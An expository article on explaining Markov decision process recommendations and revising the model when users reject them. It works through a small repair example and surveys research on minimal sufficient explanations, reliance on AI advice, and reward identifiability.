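# Revising a Decision Model After Users Reject Its Explained Recommendations

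## How a decision model makes recommendations, and the proposal to revise it when users disagree

Some advisory software uses a model of a task, with estimates of what each possible action leads to and scores for how good each outcome is, and recommends the action with the highest expected score. It can also explain a recommendation by pointing to the outcomes that decided the calculation. A user may understand the explanation and still believe that another action is better. Sometimes the user is mistaken. In other cases an estimate or score is wrong, or the model leaves out something the user knows about, and someone has to work out which part to change and by how much. Omar Zia Khan and Pascal Poupart, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, studied this problem with several co-authors between 2008 and 2013, mostly in software that advises students about courses or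 helps technicians find faults.

### Markov decision processes

The model behind the calculation is a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard way to describe step-by-step choices whose results are uncertain. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function, $\Pr(s' \mid s,a)$, gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function, $R(s,a)$, scores how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor, $\gamma$, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) point out in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* that $1-\gamma$ can also be read as the chance that the process stops at each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present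 state and action, not on how the process reached that state.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total of discounted rewards for someone who starts in $s$ and follows the rule. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected total for someone who takes a particular action now and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

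That is the immediate reward, plus the discounted average value of the states the action may lead to, with each state weighted by its probability. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and its values satisfy Bellman's optimality equation:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s') \Big)$$

The value of a state is the value of the best action available in it. Because $V^{*}$ appears on both sides of the equation, a planner usually solves for it by value iteration. The planner starts from a guess, applies the right-hand side to every state, and repeats until the values converge. It then computes the action value of each action in the current state and recommends the action with the highest value.

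A small invented repair problem shows the arithmetic. A machine is down and a technician suspects one part. The technician can replace the part at once, or run a test first and then make the replacement with the result in hand. A successful repair is worth 10, a failed one is worth −5, and the test costs 2. Replacement works with probability 0.6 if nobody has tested and 0.9 if somebody has. The job is short, so there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Working backwards from the last step:

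$$V^{*}(\text{tested}) = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 8.5$$

$$Q^{*}(\text{untested}, \text{test}) = -2 + 8.5 = 6.5$$

$$Q^{*}(\text{untested}, \text{replace}) = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-5) = 4$$

Testing wins by 2.5, so the planner recommends the test.

A repair log could show whether the probabilities in this example, 0.6 and 0.9, are about right, but not the rewards, 10 and −5, which express how much somebody minds a failed repair compared with the inconvenience of a test. Khan and Poupart's course-advising rewards also express preferences. The scale of the rewards is arbitrary too, because doubling all the rewards and the cost of the test doubles both action values and leaves their ranking unchanged.

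The two functions are easy to confuse. In the repair problem, the reward depends on the outcome (whether the machine works), but the standard notation $R(s,a)$ assigns it to the action. $R(s,a)$ is the average reward over the possible outcomes, so the 4 that a planner might store as the reward for replacing already depends on the 0.6 probability. Anyone who later corrects the 0.6 has to recompute the 4 as well, or the model will be inconsistent.

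### States that consist of variables

Real tasks have far more than a handful of states, so a factored MDP represents each state as a list of variables. The running example in the Waterloo work is a planner that recommends elective courses. *Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2008) describes it in detail. Each course has a grade variable with four possible values (Good, Pass, Fail, Not Taken). Other variables record the student's average, the number of courses completed, the subject areas covered and the number of terms elapsed. The student picks two of seven electives in each of the last three terms, which gives 21 possible actions. The rewards come only at the end, for passing six courses and for covering three subject areas.

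Seven electives and four prerequisite courses, with four grades each, already allow $4^{11}$ combinations, about 4.2 million. With the other variables the total in the 2009 version came to 117.4 million states. Nobody could fill in a table of transitions between that many states, and the factored form makes it unnecessary, because it splits the transition function into a product of small pieces:

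$$\Pr(s' \mid s,a) = \prod_i \Pr(X'_i \mid \text{par}(X'_i))$$

Here $X'_i$ is the next value of one variable and $\text{par}(X'_i)$ is its "parents", the few variables on which it directly depends. The grade in an elective depends only on the student's average, which takes two values, and on the grades in the prerequisites, which take four values each. An elective with one prerequisite therefore needs $2 \times 4 = 8$ grade distributions, no matter how many million states the whole model has. The probabilities were set by hand in 2008, but by 2009 they were being estimated from the records of 14,000 Waterloo undergraduates.

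The model applies a single number to many states, so changing it to settle one dispute affects other students too. If a designer raises the chance of a good grade in one course because one student complained, the forecast changes for every student with the same average and the same prerequisite grade. A consideration that has no variable in the model, such as whether the student finds the subject interesting, cannot affect the advice.

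### Why a recommender cannot simply experiment

The usual remedy for an uncertain model is reinforcement learning, in which a system sometimes takes the action it currently rates best and sometimes tries other actions to learn what they do. Khan's doctoral thesis, *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2013), explains why this breaks down when the system only advises and a person acts. To explore, the system must recommend actions that may well be bad, which is unacceptable in many fields. People also decline advice that looks bad to them, and if they never carry out an action, the system cannot observe the outcome and learn that the action was poor. Similarly, it cannot learn that an action is good if users distrust the advice and don't follow it.

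If a technician always replaces the part at once, the log collects results only for immediate replacement. The 0.6 estimate improves with experience, but the 0.9 estimate for tested repairs stays where the designer set it. If 0.9 is too high, the planner will go on recommending the test indefinitely. Khan adds that a person who ignores a recommendation and does something else may assume that the software has taken that choice into account. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, and getting the same advice the next time is then annoying.

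Willing users don't supply much data either. Khan, Poupart and Agosta, in *Iterative Model Refinement of Recommender MDPs Based on Expert Feedback*, a conference paper also from 2013, note that users are hard to recruit and that one action can take a person anywhere from a few seconds to several months. Machine faults are also rare. Khan contrasts this with a system that watches somebody drive a car, which can take hundreds of readings a second. The course-advising planner gets three decisions per student, each lasting a term.

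When an expert rejects a recommendation and names another action, the system gets information about the bad action without anyone having to carry it out. The expert may also be drawing on years of cases that no log contains. Unlike an outcome, though, the correction is evidence of what the expert believes or wants, and the belief can be wrong.

### How the proposal took shape

The early Waterloo papers cover only explanation. In the 2008 workshop paper, Khan and colleagues describe an imaginary student who takes one of two recommended courses, replaces the other with a different elective, and passes both. The planner bases its next recommendation on the student's new state, but the disagreement does not change the model's transition or reward functions.

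The 2009 conference paper, the group's best-known paper on explanation, does not propose revising the model. It introduces the minimal sufficient explanation (the fewest statements about likely outcomes and their rewards that prove an action optimal in the model), which is meant to win users' trust and help designers find errors. For future work, Khan and colleagues propose using domain-specific information and extending the method to partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the planner must infer the state from observations. In their study with Waterloo students, the students at first disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of 111 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in 9 of those. In most of the rest, the decision depended on something the model had no variable for, and Khan and colleagues concluded that no explanation could have changed those students' minds. They did not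 pursue the matter further. Poupart, Khan and Black's February 2010 talk, *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making*, does not list revision among its next steps either.

The proposal to revise the model came three months later, in a separate project on fault diagnosis with John Mark Agosta of Intel. In *Refining Diagnostic POMDPs with User Feedback*, Khan, Poupart and Agosta (2010) start from a model in which the hidden states are the root causes of a fault and the actions are tests and repairs. They count it as positive feedback when the technician follows the system's recommendation and as negative feedback when the technician does something else, which they take as a sign of "an inaccurate or incomplete model". Either way, the model must then give the higher value to the action the technician chose. The first step is to adjust the numbers in the transition, reward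 and observation functions (the last gives the probability of each test result). If the adjusted model differs greatly from the old one, the designer should also consider adding links between variables.

The 2010 paper is a short plan without experiments, and it does not mention explaining the recommendations. The plan uses only the technician's behaviour to detect disagreement, so a technician who never noticed a recommendation would count as disagreeing with it, just like one who had considered it carefully and rejected it.

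In *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* (2011), Khan, Poupart and Black proposed that the system should automatically update the transition and reward functions if a user or expert disagrees with the optimal policy "despite the explanation". They held that a proper understanding of the existing model must come before any such update, and that only explanations can provide it.

An MDP's recommendation follows from its transition and reward functions by theorems of probability and utility, so if the program is correct and the solution exact, only those two functions need checking. In an older rule-based expert system, the reasoning itself may be at fault, so a specialist has to inspect which rules fired and in what order. The explanation of an MDP's recommendation shows only that the action is best if the two functions are right. A user who has followed the explanation and still rejects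 the action is therefore, unless confused, rejecting something in those functions. The explanation lets a rejection serve as evidence about particular parts of the model, which the 2010 scheme could not do.

Khan and colleagues barely sketch the proposal as a method. They give it a couple of sentences in the discussion and one in the conclusion, where they speak of closing the loop. They do not explain how to choose between changing the transition function and changing the reward function when either would satisfy the user, or how large the change should be. They also treat users and experts alike, though a student who dislikes a course and an adviser who knows its failure rate give the system quite different information.

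By 2013 the programme had become more definite and narrower. Khan opens his thesis by claiming that an expert's rejection of an explanation indicates a deficiency in the model. He retells the student study, adding that no explanation could have changed those students' opinions "without first enriching the model further". However, his algorithm for MDPs adjusts the transition probabilities until the planner's choices agree with the expert's, rather than enriching the model, and it assumes the reward function is already correct. It also accepts feedback only from domain experts, whose choices the thesis treats as correct. The 2011 paper had called for revising both functions together, which Khan lists as future work. He tests explanations on course advising and handwashing prompts, and tests revision separately on artificial problems and manufacturing faults. Nobody in these experiments reads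 an explanation, rejects it, and then receives advice from the revised model.

The repair problem is small enough to follow a rejection all the way through. The planner recommends the test and explains why: testing raises the chance of a working machine from 0.6 to 0.9, which is worth 4.5 points ($0.3 \times 15$, since success and failure are 15 apart), and it costs only 2. The technician understands this and says that the part should be replaced at once. In the form that Khan gives it, such a rejection places a feedback constraint on the model, namely that the technician's action must have an action value at least as high as any other action in that state:

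$$Q^{*}(\text{untested}, \text{replace}) \ge Q^{*}(\text{untested}, \text{test})$$

The left side is currently 4 and the right side is 6.5. Either a higher chance that immediate replacement succeeds or a more expensive test would close the gap. The technician has not indicated which of these is the problem.

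## How the system explains a recommendation, and why explanation should come before revision

The technician in the repair problem read the planner's reasons before rejecting the test. Khan and colleagues' method for building a minimal sufficient explanation determines which parts of the model a user sees before objecting.

### Building the explanation

An action value sums over every state the process might reach, far too many to list for a reader. Khan and colleagues rewrite the sum using occupancy frequencies. The occupancy frequency of a state is the expected, discounted number of visits to it by someone who starts in $s_0$ and follows the policy $\pi$:

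$$\lambda^\pi_{s_0}(s') = \delta(s', s_0) + \gamma \sum_s \Pr(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, \lambda^\pi_{s_0}(s)$$

Here $\delta(s', s_0)$ is 1 if $s'$ is the starting state and 0 otherwise. The rest counts the arrivals from other states. Multiplying each state's frequency by its reward and adding up the products gives the value of the policy:

$$V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_s \lambda^\pi_{s_0}(s)\, R(s, \pi(s))$$

The total is the same as in Bellman's equation, but each product now gives the contribution of one kind of outcome. Many states earn the same reward, so the method groups them into scenarios. A scenario is the set of all states with the same values for a few variables, such as six courses completed in the final term. The course planner has millions of states but needs only four products, because it has two degree requirements and the student either earns the reward for each or doesn't. The other test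 case, a planner that prompts people with dementia through washing their hands, has 207,360 states and 19 products.

Frequencies can exceed 1. One handwashing explanation, written for a nurse or caregiver, justifies doing nothing for the moment partly because this leads to the "no prompt" scenario about 12.71 times. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a limit of 100 steps, the frequencies add up to just under 20, so 12.71 means the person washes without a prompt for nearly two thirds of the discounted time.

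The software puts each term into one of three sentence templates. If the recommended action leads to a scenario at least twice as often as any other action, the software describes it as the only action likely to do so. If its frequency is the highest by a smaller margin, the wording is "as high as any other action". Otherwise the sentence gives only the frequency. The same templates work for low frequencies, when an action is good because it avoids something. A bad action can have the highest frequency for some attractive scenario, so a true sentence of this kind doesn't prove that the action is best.

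Khan and colleagues therefore require the sentences together to be sufficient. The software assumes the worst about every term it leaves out, replacing that term's reward with the lowest reward in the model, $r_{\min}$. If $E$ is the set of terms in the explanation, the guaranteed value is

$$V_E = \sum_{i \in E} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{j \notin E} \lambda_j r_{\min}$$

An explanation is sufficient when $V_E$ is higher than the action value of every other action. To find the shortest sufficient explanation, the software calculates how much each term would add to $V_E$, which is $\lambda_i (r_i - r_{\min})$, then adds the terms from largest to smallest contribution until $V_E$ exceeds the action value of the second-best action.

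In the repair problem, the recommended policy is to test and then replace. It has three terms, and the lowest reward is −5:

| Scenario | Frequency | Reward | Contribution | Contribution if omitted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine works | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | −4.5 | 13.5 |
| Technician pays for the test | 1 | −2 | −2 | −5 | 3 |
| Repair fails | 0.1 | −5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

With no sentences in the explanation, the guaranteed value of testing is −10. A sentence about the working machine raises it to 3.5, which is still below the 4 points for replacing the part at once. A sentence about the test fee raises it to 6.5, and the software stops there. The technician reads that testing leads to a working machine about 0.9 times, as high as any other action, and that testing is the only action likely to lead to paying for a test. The fee is an odd reason to recommend testing, but the software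 includes it because an omitted fee would count as −5, as bad as a failed repair, and testing would no longer be guaranteed to be the best action.

The explanations are short in practice. Of 182 starting states in the course problem, 134 needed one sentence and 48 needed two. In the handwashing problem, explanations for 382 random starting states needed between two and six of the 19 possible terms. Explanations get longer when the decision is close. In the course problem, the second-best action was worth on average 46% as much as the best when one sentence was enough, and 81% as much when two were needed. A long explanation therefore suggests that a small change to the model could reverse the advice.

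The program has a complete proof, but the templates print only its scenarios and frequencies, leaving out the rewards and the value of the runner-up. Students in the Waterloo study kept asking why one action was better than another, especially when they preferred the other one. In response, Khan and colleagues extended the system to fill in the same terms for the student's own choice.

The extension matters for revision. Suppose the technician knows from experience that immediate replacement works 80% of the time, not 60%. Replacing at once is then worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 5 = 7$, which beats 6.5, so the planner's advice is wrong. The two sentences above leave out the 0.6, so the technician sees the faulty number, and can correct it, only when the explanation includes the comparison of 0.9 with 0.6.

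### What students and advisers made of the explanations

Thirty-seven computer science students took part in the study. Each saw five recommendations with explanations, three generated by the system and two written by human advisers, so the system's explanations received 111 judgements. Students said the explanation gave useful extra information for the decision in 79 of these judgements, and believed it was accurate in 84.

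Nine of the 26 students who initially disagreed changed their minds after seeing an explanation. This is the group's best evidence that some disagreement comes from not knowing the planner's reasons. But the study had no comparison group that saw the recommendation a second time without an explanation, and nobody checked whether the recommended courses suited those nine students better. The study is therefore stronger evidence that explanations change people's minds than that the students had been mistaken.

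The 17 remaining disagreements are also harder to interpret than the summary suggests. Only 65 of the 111 judgements said that the explanation was understandable without further information, so some of the 17 may have come from students who hadn't followed it. The published figures don't show how many. The other answers, though, support Khan and colleagues' view that gaps in the model caused most of the 17. In 77 judgements the student wanted more information, and when asked what kind, students mostly described a model that also covered their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of the courses. The advisers had similarly said that they weigh a student's interests and career path, and even stereotypes about particular courses and professors, and they doubted that an online system could replace them.

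Most students (24 of 37) found the advisers' explanations easier to understand, and 21 found the two kinds together more convincing than either alone. Khan reports in his thesis that a later study by Dodson and colleagues, also on course advising, found that users accepted natural-language explanations more readily than his templates.

### The argument for explaining first

Khan and colleagues barely argue for putting explanation before revision. The case for this order rests on three claims, some better supported than others.

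Some disagreement comes from misunderstanding. If the course planner had revised itself at the first sign of disagreement, nine of its 26 revisions would have addressed objections that the students dropped after reading a sentence or two of explanation.

An explanation also narrows down what the user is objecting to. The 2011 paper describes designers who adjust one parameter after another until the output looks right but still can't tell whether the policy matches their requirements. An explanation shows them which components determined a particular recommendation. A student who doubts the 0.86 frequency of finishing six courses is questioning the transition function, while one who doesn't care about covering three subject areas is questioning the reward function. Without the explanation, a designer would know only that both students rejected the same pair of courses.

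Finally, a blind revision can satisfy the user and still damage the model. In the repair problem, the system could match the technician's choice by raising the cost of the test in the model. If the real error is the 0.6, the planner would then recommend the test too rarely for every other machine that uses it. The technician would have no reason to complain about this machine, so the error could remain for a long time.

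Explaining a recommendation before revising the model takes little time. Once the Waterloo system had computed the policy, it took about one second per explanation for course advising and four for handwashing on a laptop of the time. Explanation should come first because an explanation computed after the revision describes the revised model, and by then the user's original objection may be impossible to interpret.

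The argument has a gap because explanations of this kind, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, "cannot justify the correctness of the transition or reward function". The sentence about 0.9 is the same whether the number comes from thousands of repairs or from a designer's guess. The worst case also covers only the outcomes in the model. If a failed repair could wreck the machine and the designer never entered that outcome, the −5 that the proof relies on is too optimistic. A few of the Waterloo students wanted to know how many records the probabilities were based on, which the templates don't show.

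Explaining first therefore helps only if explanations persuade users more often when the recommendation is right than when it is wrong. If they persuade equally often in both cases, users will also drop some valid objections that the designer could have used to correct the model.

### Explanations can win agreement with wrong advice

Research on AI assistance has tested this directly, though mostly with one-off predictions rather than plans. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed that the earlier studies in which explanations helped had used tasks where the AI was much better than people. In one of those studies, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87% of the time. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often raises their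 accuracy, whether or not they understand it.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate: judging the sentiment of beer reviews and book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. Across 1,626 participants, people with AI help did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations gave no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. In a pilot study, people were less likely to follow wrong advice when the AI also highlighted the evidence for the runner-up answer, but explaining only the predicted answer still gave better results overall.

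Research on language models supports the same conclusion. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

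*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode wrong advice was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. These figures give a rough estimate of how strongly a rejection suggests that the advice was wrong. Without explanations, people rejected wrong advice 1.33 times as often as correct advice (40.0% against 30.1%). With explanations, the ratio was 1.48 (37.7% against 25.4%). A rejection after an explanation would then be slightly better evidence that the advice was wrong, but the experiment could not establish that explanations affected the two kinds of advice differently, and the paper warns against concluding that they help people tell correct advice from wrong advice. Even a ratio of 1.48 is modest. If a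 planner is right nine times out of ten, a rejection with that ratio would raise the chance that it is wrong from 10% to about 14%.

Explanations don't always change behaviour. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations made no significant difference to how much advice people accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that participants spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan, and the paper concludes that the explanation worked as a "reassurance cue". People who study the explanation instead of the plan are less able to notice what the explanation leaves out.

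Many people barely read explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. However, the hidden instruction was in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and across the study people took roughly half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. Users who disagree probably read explanations most carefully, which is somewhat reassuring because the method depends on them.

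In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI used its explanations more often, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. These are correlations, and people who doubt the AI may simply look for evidence more often. Still, they are consistent with the effect of sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

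None of these participants was an experienced technician disagreeing with a planner's recommendation about a machine they knew well, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Its direction is still a reason to be careful about what counts as a successful explanation. A system should record the user's first preference before showing its reasons, because an objection withdrawn after an explanation may have been correct. It should show the numbers for the user's choice beside those for the recommendation and state where each number came from. A technician who was told that the 0.9 is only a designer's guess would have good reason to question it. A system that learned which explanations win the most agreement would be rewarded for leaving that out.

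### Other ways of finding the reasons

Minimal sufficient explanations pick out the terms that add the most to the value of the recommended action. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a number in the model as a cause of an action if changing it, perhaps together with other numbers, would have led the planner to choose differently. The number's responsibility is $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is how many other numbers have to change with it. In the repair problem, the 0.6, the 0.9 and the test fee can each reverse the recommendation alone, so each has a responsibility of 1. The method lists the numbers that might be wrong, which is close to what a designer needs before a revision, but it can't identify which one is wrong.

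Nashed and colleagues' method can look for an explanation in the current state, the rewards, the transition probabilities or the values of later states. They criticise earlier methods, including Khan's, for usually examining only one component of the model. This is a little harsh on Khan, since an occupancy frequency already incorporates the transition probabilities. But a term in his explanation multiplies a probability by a reward, and someone correcting the model has to separate the two again.

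One of their examples shows how an explanation can expose a badly chosen reward. A robot moves around a grid with four goals and can stop for repairs. When the robot loses 1 point for a repair, the rewards at two of the goals are causes of its move to the left. When the designer gives repairs a reward of 2 points instead, only one of those two rewards remains a cause, because the robot now goes to the service point and collects the repair reward over and over. A designer who expected the other goal to matter can see from the explanation that it doesn't. Khan's method would probably reveal the same fault through a very high frequency for repairs.

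In a study with about 200 participants, Nashed and colleagues compared seven kinds of explanation for the behaviour of a simulated car on a highway. Khan's ranked sixth. People preferred reasons drawn from the current situation, such as an empty lane, to reasons based on rewards or probabilities. But the researchers phrased every explanation as the same kind of "because" sentence and asked people which would best help someone understand the car. They didn't test whether participants could use the explanations to spot a faulty model. Explanations based on rewards may be less appealing but still be the ones that help a designer find a wrong reward.

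Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (2025), start with the alternative the user had in mind and simplify the model as far as they can while keeping the answer to the user's question true. In their example, a robot cook says that it can't bake a cake. Its full model covers the motion of its arm and the chance that things slip, but the explanation can omit both because the robot has no whisk, which is enough to make the cake impossible. The user sees a small model in which mixing requires a whisk. The user can check this explanation against the kitchen and, if they know there is a whisk in the drawer, correct the fact that led the robot to refuse.

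Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, search for a change to the model that would make the system behave as an observer expected. The observer expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. The software changes the model so that the taxi can drive through walls and retrains its policy, but the taxi still takes the detour. The software then removes the need for fuel, and the taxi goes straight to the passenger. The observer probably didn't know that the taxi needed fuel. The method works only if the software can try changes that are meaningful to the observer, and a change that produces the expected behavior doesn't prove that the observer had it in mind.

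The change that explains the taxi's detour is also a candidate revision of the model. If the taxi's tank is nearly empty, the observer should learn about the fuel, an approach known as model reconciliation. If the taxi has plenty of fuel and the model has the level wrong, the observer was right and the model needs correcting. The search returns the same change in both cases, so someone has to check the tank to find out which case applies.

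## What a rejection can mean once the explanation has been understood

In the taxi example, checking the fuel tank settles whether the observer or the model was mistaken. When a technician understands the planner's reasoning about the test but still wants to replace the part at once, the designer has more to check. One of the model's probabilities or rewards may be wrong, or the model may lack a variable that matters for this machine. The planner may have solved a sound model badly. The technician may be wrong about how often immediate replacement works, or may have picked the wrong option by accident.

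The technician's reply to the explanation helps to separate these causes:

| Cause | Typical reply | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong transition probability | "That will not happen" | Compare with records of past outcomes |
| User's false belief about outcomes | "That will not happen" | Compare with records of past outcomes |
| Wrong reward | "I do not care about that" | Ask what the user would give up for it |
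| Missing variable | "You left something out" | Split the records by the new variable |
| Planner's error | "By your own numbers, mine is better" | Solve the model again, exactly |
| Slip | "That is not what I meant" | Ask again |

The technician may give the same reply whether the model has a wrong probability or the technician has a false belief, because in both cases the technician expects different outcomes from those in the model. The reply shows that the disagreement is about the transition function, but not who is right. A vaguer reply, such as "The test isn't worth it," could mean that the penalty for testing should be more than 2 points or that the test improves the odds by less than 0.3, so the designer has to ask which.

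The designer can look for a planning error without involving the user. Khan and colleagues point out that no sufficient explanation exists for an action that isn't optimal, since another action has a higher value. Suppose the test cost 5 points and the planner, to save computation, rounded the 0.9 up to 1. It would value testing at 5 and recommend it over immediate replacement, which is worth 4. The true value of testing would be 3.5, so the explanation software could include every term and still fall short of 4. The designer would then know to fix the planner, not the model. This check works only if the software takes its frequencies from the model, because an explanation that used the planner's rounded number would appear to prove that testing was the best action.

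A missing variable can look like a wrong probability. Suppose half of the machines have a visibly cracked part, and immediate replacement works 90% of the time on those and 30% of the time on the others, so the average success rate is 0.6. A technician looking at a cracked part is right that 0.6 is too low for that machine, but the success rate in the repair log will still be 0.6. If the designer raises the number to satisfy the technician, the planner will also recommend immediate replacement for uncracked parts, where it is worth −0.5 and testing is worth 6.5. Most of the students who still rejected the Waterloo course planner's recommendations after the explanation had a complaint of this type.

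Slips are most likely when two actions have similar values. Many methods for inferring preferences assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If the model's points are on the right scale for that formula, a technician who agreed with the model completely would still choose immediate replacement about 8% of the time. Two independent slips would happen about 0.6% of the time, so asking again usually clears up a slip but not a false belief. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, warn that people are irrational in systematic ways, and that a method that treats repeated mistakes as noise will infer the wrong preferences.

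### One rejection, several revisions

Suppose the designer has ruled out a slip and a planning error. Write $p$ for the chance that immediate replacement works, $q$ for the chance after a test, $S$ and $F$ for the rewards of a successful and a failed repair, and $c$ for the cost of the test. The feedback constraint from the technician's rejection then simplifies to

$$(q-p)(S-F) \le c$$

The left side is the value the test adds, 4.5 points in the current model, and the right side is the cost of the test, 2 points. The rejection places one condition on five numbers. Raising $p$ from 0.6 to at least 0.767 would satisfy it, as would raising the cost of the test to at least 4.5 or the reward for a failed repair from −5 to at least 3.33.

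Rewarding failure is absurd, since it would treat a machine that still doesn't work as a good result, a third as good as a working one. A person sees this immediately, but an algorithm that accepts any change satisfying the constraint would not rule it out. Preferring small changes doesn't determine which revision to choose, because a rise of 0.167 in a probability and a rise of 2.5 points in a cost have no common unit. Mixed revisions, such as a success rate of 0.7 with a test cost of 3, also satisfy the constraint. A technician in a hurry might also care less about a repair that comes one step later, and a discount factor of about 0.7 would be enough to reverse the advice.

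Now add a second machine, on which immediate replacement works 70% of the time. Everything else is the same. The planner values replacement at 5.5 and testing at 6.5, recommends the test again, and this time the technician agrees. The table gives the value of replacing at once, then the value of testing, under each revision:

| Revision | First machine (technician replaces) | Second machine (technician tests) |
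|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 6.5 | 5.5 and 6.5 |
| Success rate on the first machine raised to 0.767 | 6.5 and 6.5 | 5.5 and 6.5 |
| Cost of the test raised to 4.5 | 4 and 4 | 5.5 and 4 |
| Reward for failure raised to 3.33 | 7.33 and 7.33 | 8 and 7.33 |

Both reward revisions now fail because they would make the planner skip the test on the second machine, where the technician wants it. Larger changes to the same rewards make this worse. Lowering the discount factor fails for the same reason, as does lowering the 0.9 if both machines share it. The higher success rate on the first machine fits both of the technician's answers.

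Accepting the test on the second machine means that $c/(S-F)$ is at most 0.2, and rejecting it on the first means that the same ratio is at least $0.9-p$. Together, the two answers imply that $p$ is at least 0.7, whatever the rewards are, provided that a success is worth more than a failure. So the technician thinks immediate replacement is at least as likely to succeed on the first machine as on the second, while the model ranks the machines in the opposite order. The designer can check the technician's claim against the repair log.

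This reasoning depends on the two machines sharing their rewards. If the cost of the test can differ by machine, the designer can fit both answers by setting it to 4.5 on the first and leaving it at 2 on the second. A third machine would add a third cost to adjust. No answer from the technician could contradict such a model, so its agreement with the answers is not evidence for it. The higher success rate also remained consistent with the answers partly because the model gives each machine its own rate. However, records can show that a success rate of 0.767 is wrong, but they can't be used to check a cost that expresses inconvenience, because the log doesn't record it.

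Sometimes a test really is more trouble on one machine, perhaps because the technician has to remove a heavy panel first. The designer can then assign the higher cost to the panel instead of the machine. That cost will apply to every machine with such a panel, so the technician's answers about those machines can contradict it.

### What choices reveal about rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour, and its theorems show how much of the difficulty in the repair example is unavoidable. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recall the simplest failure, which is that a constant reward makes every action optimal and is therefore consistent with any behaviour. Setting all the rewards in the repair problem to zero also satisfies the feedback constraint, because both actions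 then have a value of zero. This is one reason to require a margin between the preferred action and the others.

Cao and his co-authors study a person who gains a small bonus for varying their choices, and who therefore takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. How often such a person chooses each action shows how strongly they prefer it, which is far more than a yes or no from a technician. Even so, complete knowledge of the policy doesn't determine the reward. For any number $v(s)$ that one cares to assign to each state, the reward function

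$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces exactly the policy $\pi$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus for variety. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy fixes $n(k-1)$ of them and leaves one free number per state. The cause is that an action value adds the immediate reward to the value of what comes later, and behaviour reveals only the total.

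In the repair problem, the designer could turn the 2-point penalty for the test into a 1-point bonus and take 3 points off every repair that follows a test. Testing would still be worth 6.5, and the advice would be the same. The advice would differ, though, if a new instrument gave a result only one time in three. With the original rewards, testing would then be worth 3.5, and the planner would recommend immediate replacement. With the altered rewards, every inconclusive test would earn another bonus, so testing would be worth 8.5 and the planner would recommend testing until there is a result.

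A second environment removes most of this freedom. Cao and colleagues prove that when two people face sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors, either their policies determine a shared reward function up to an added constant, or no shared reward function exists. The two machines are a small example of the second case, because with the model's probabilities, no single set of sensible rewards explains both of the technician's answers.

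Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate harmless ambiguity, such as a constant added to every reward, from ambiguity that more observations can remove. Their learner can watch a person act in any environment it chooses, and the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. A designer could imitate this by asking the technician about hypothetical machines. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers groups of two or three experts, including two who work in the same environment and differ only in how much they discount the future. The designer could similarly combine answers from several technicians, though they may not want the same things.

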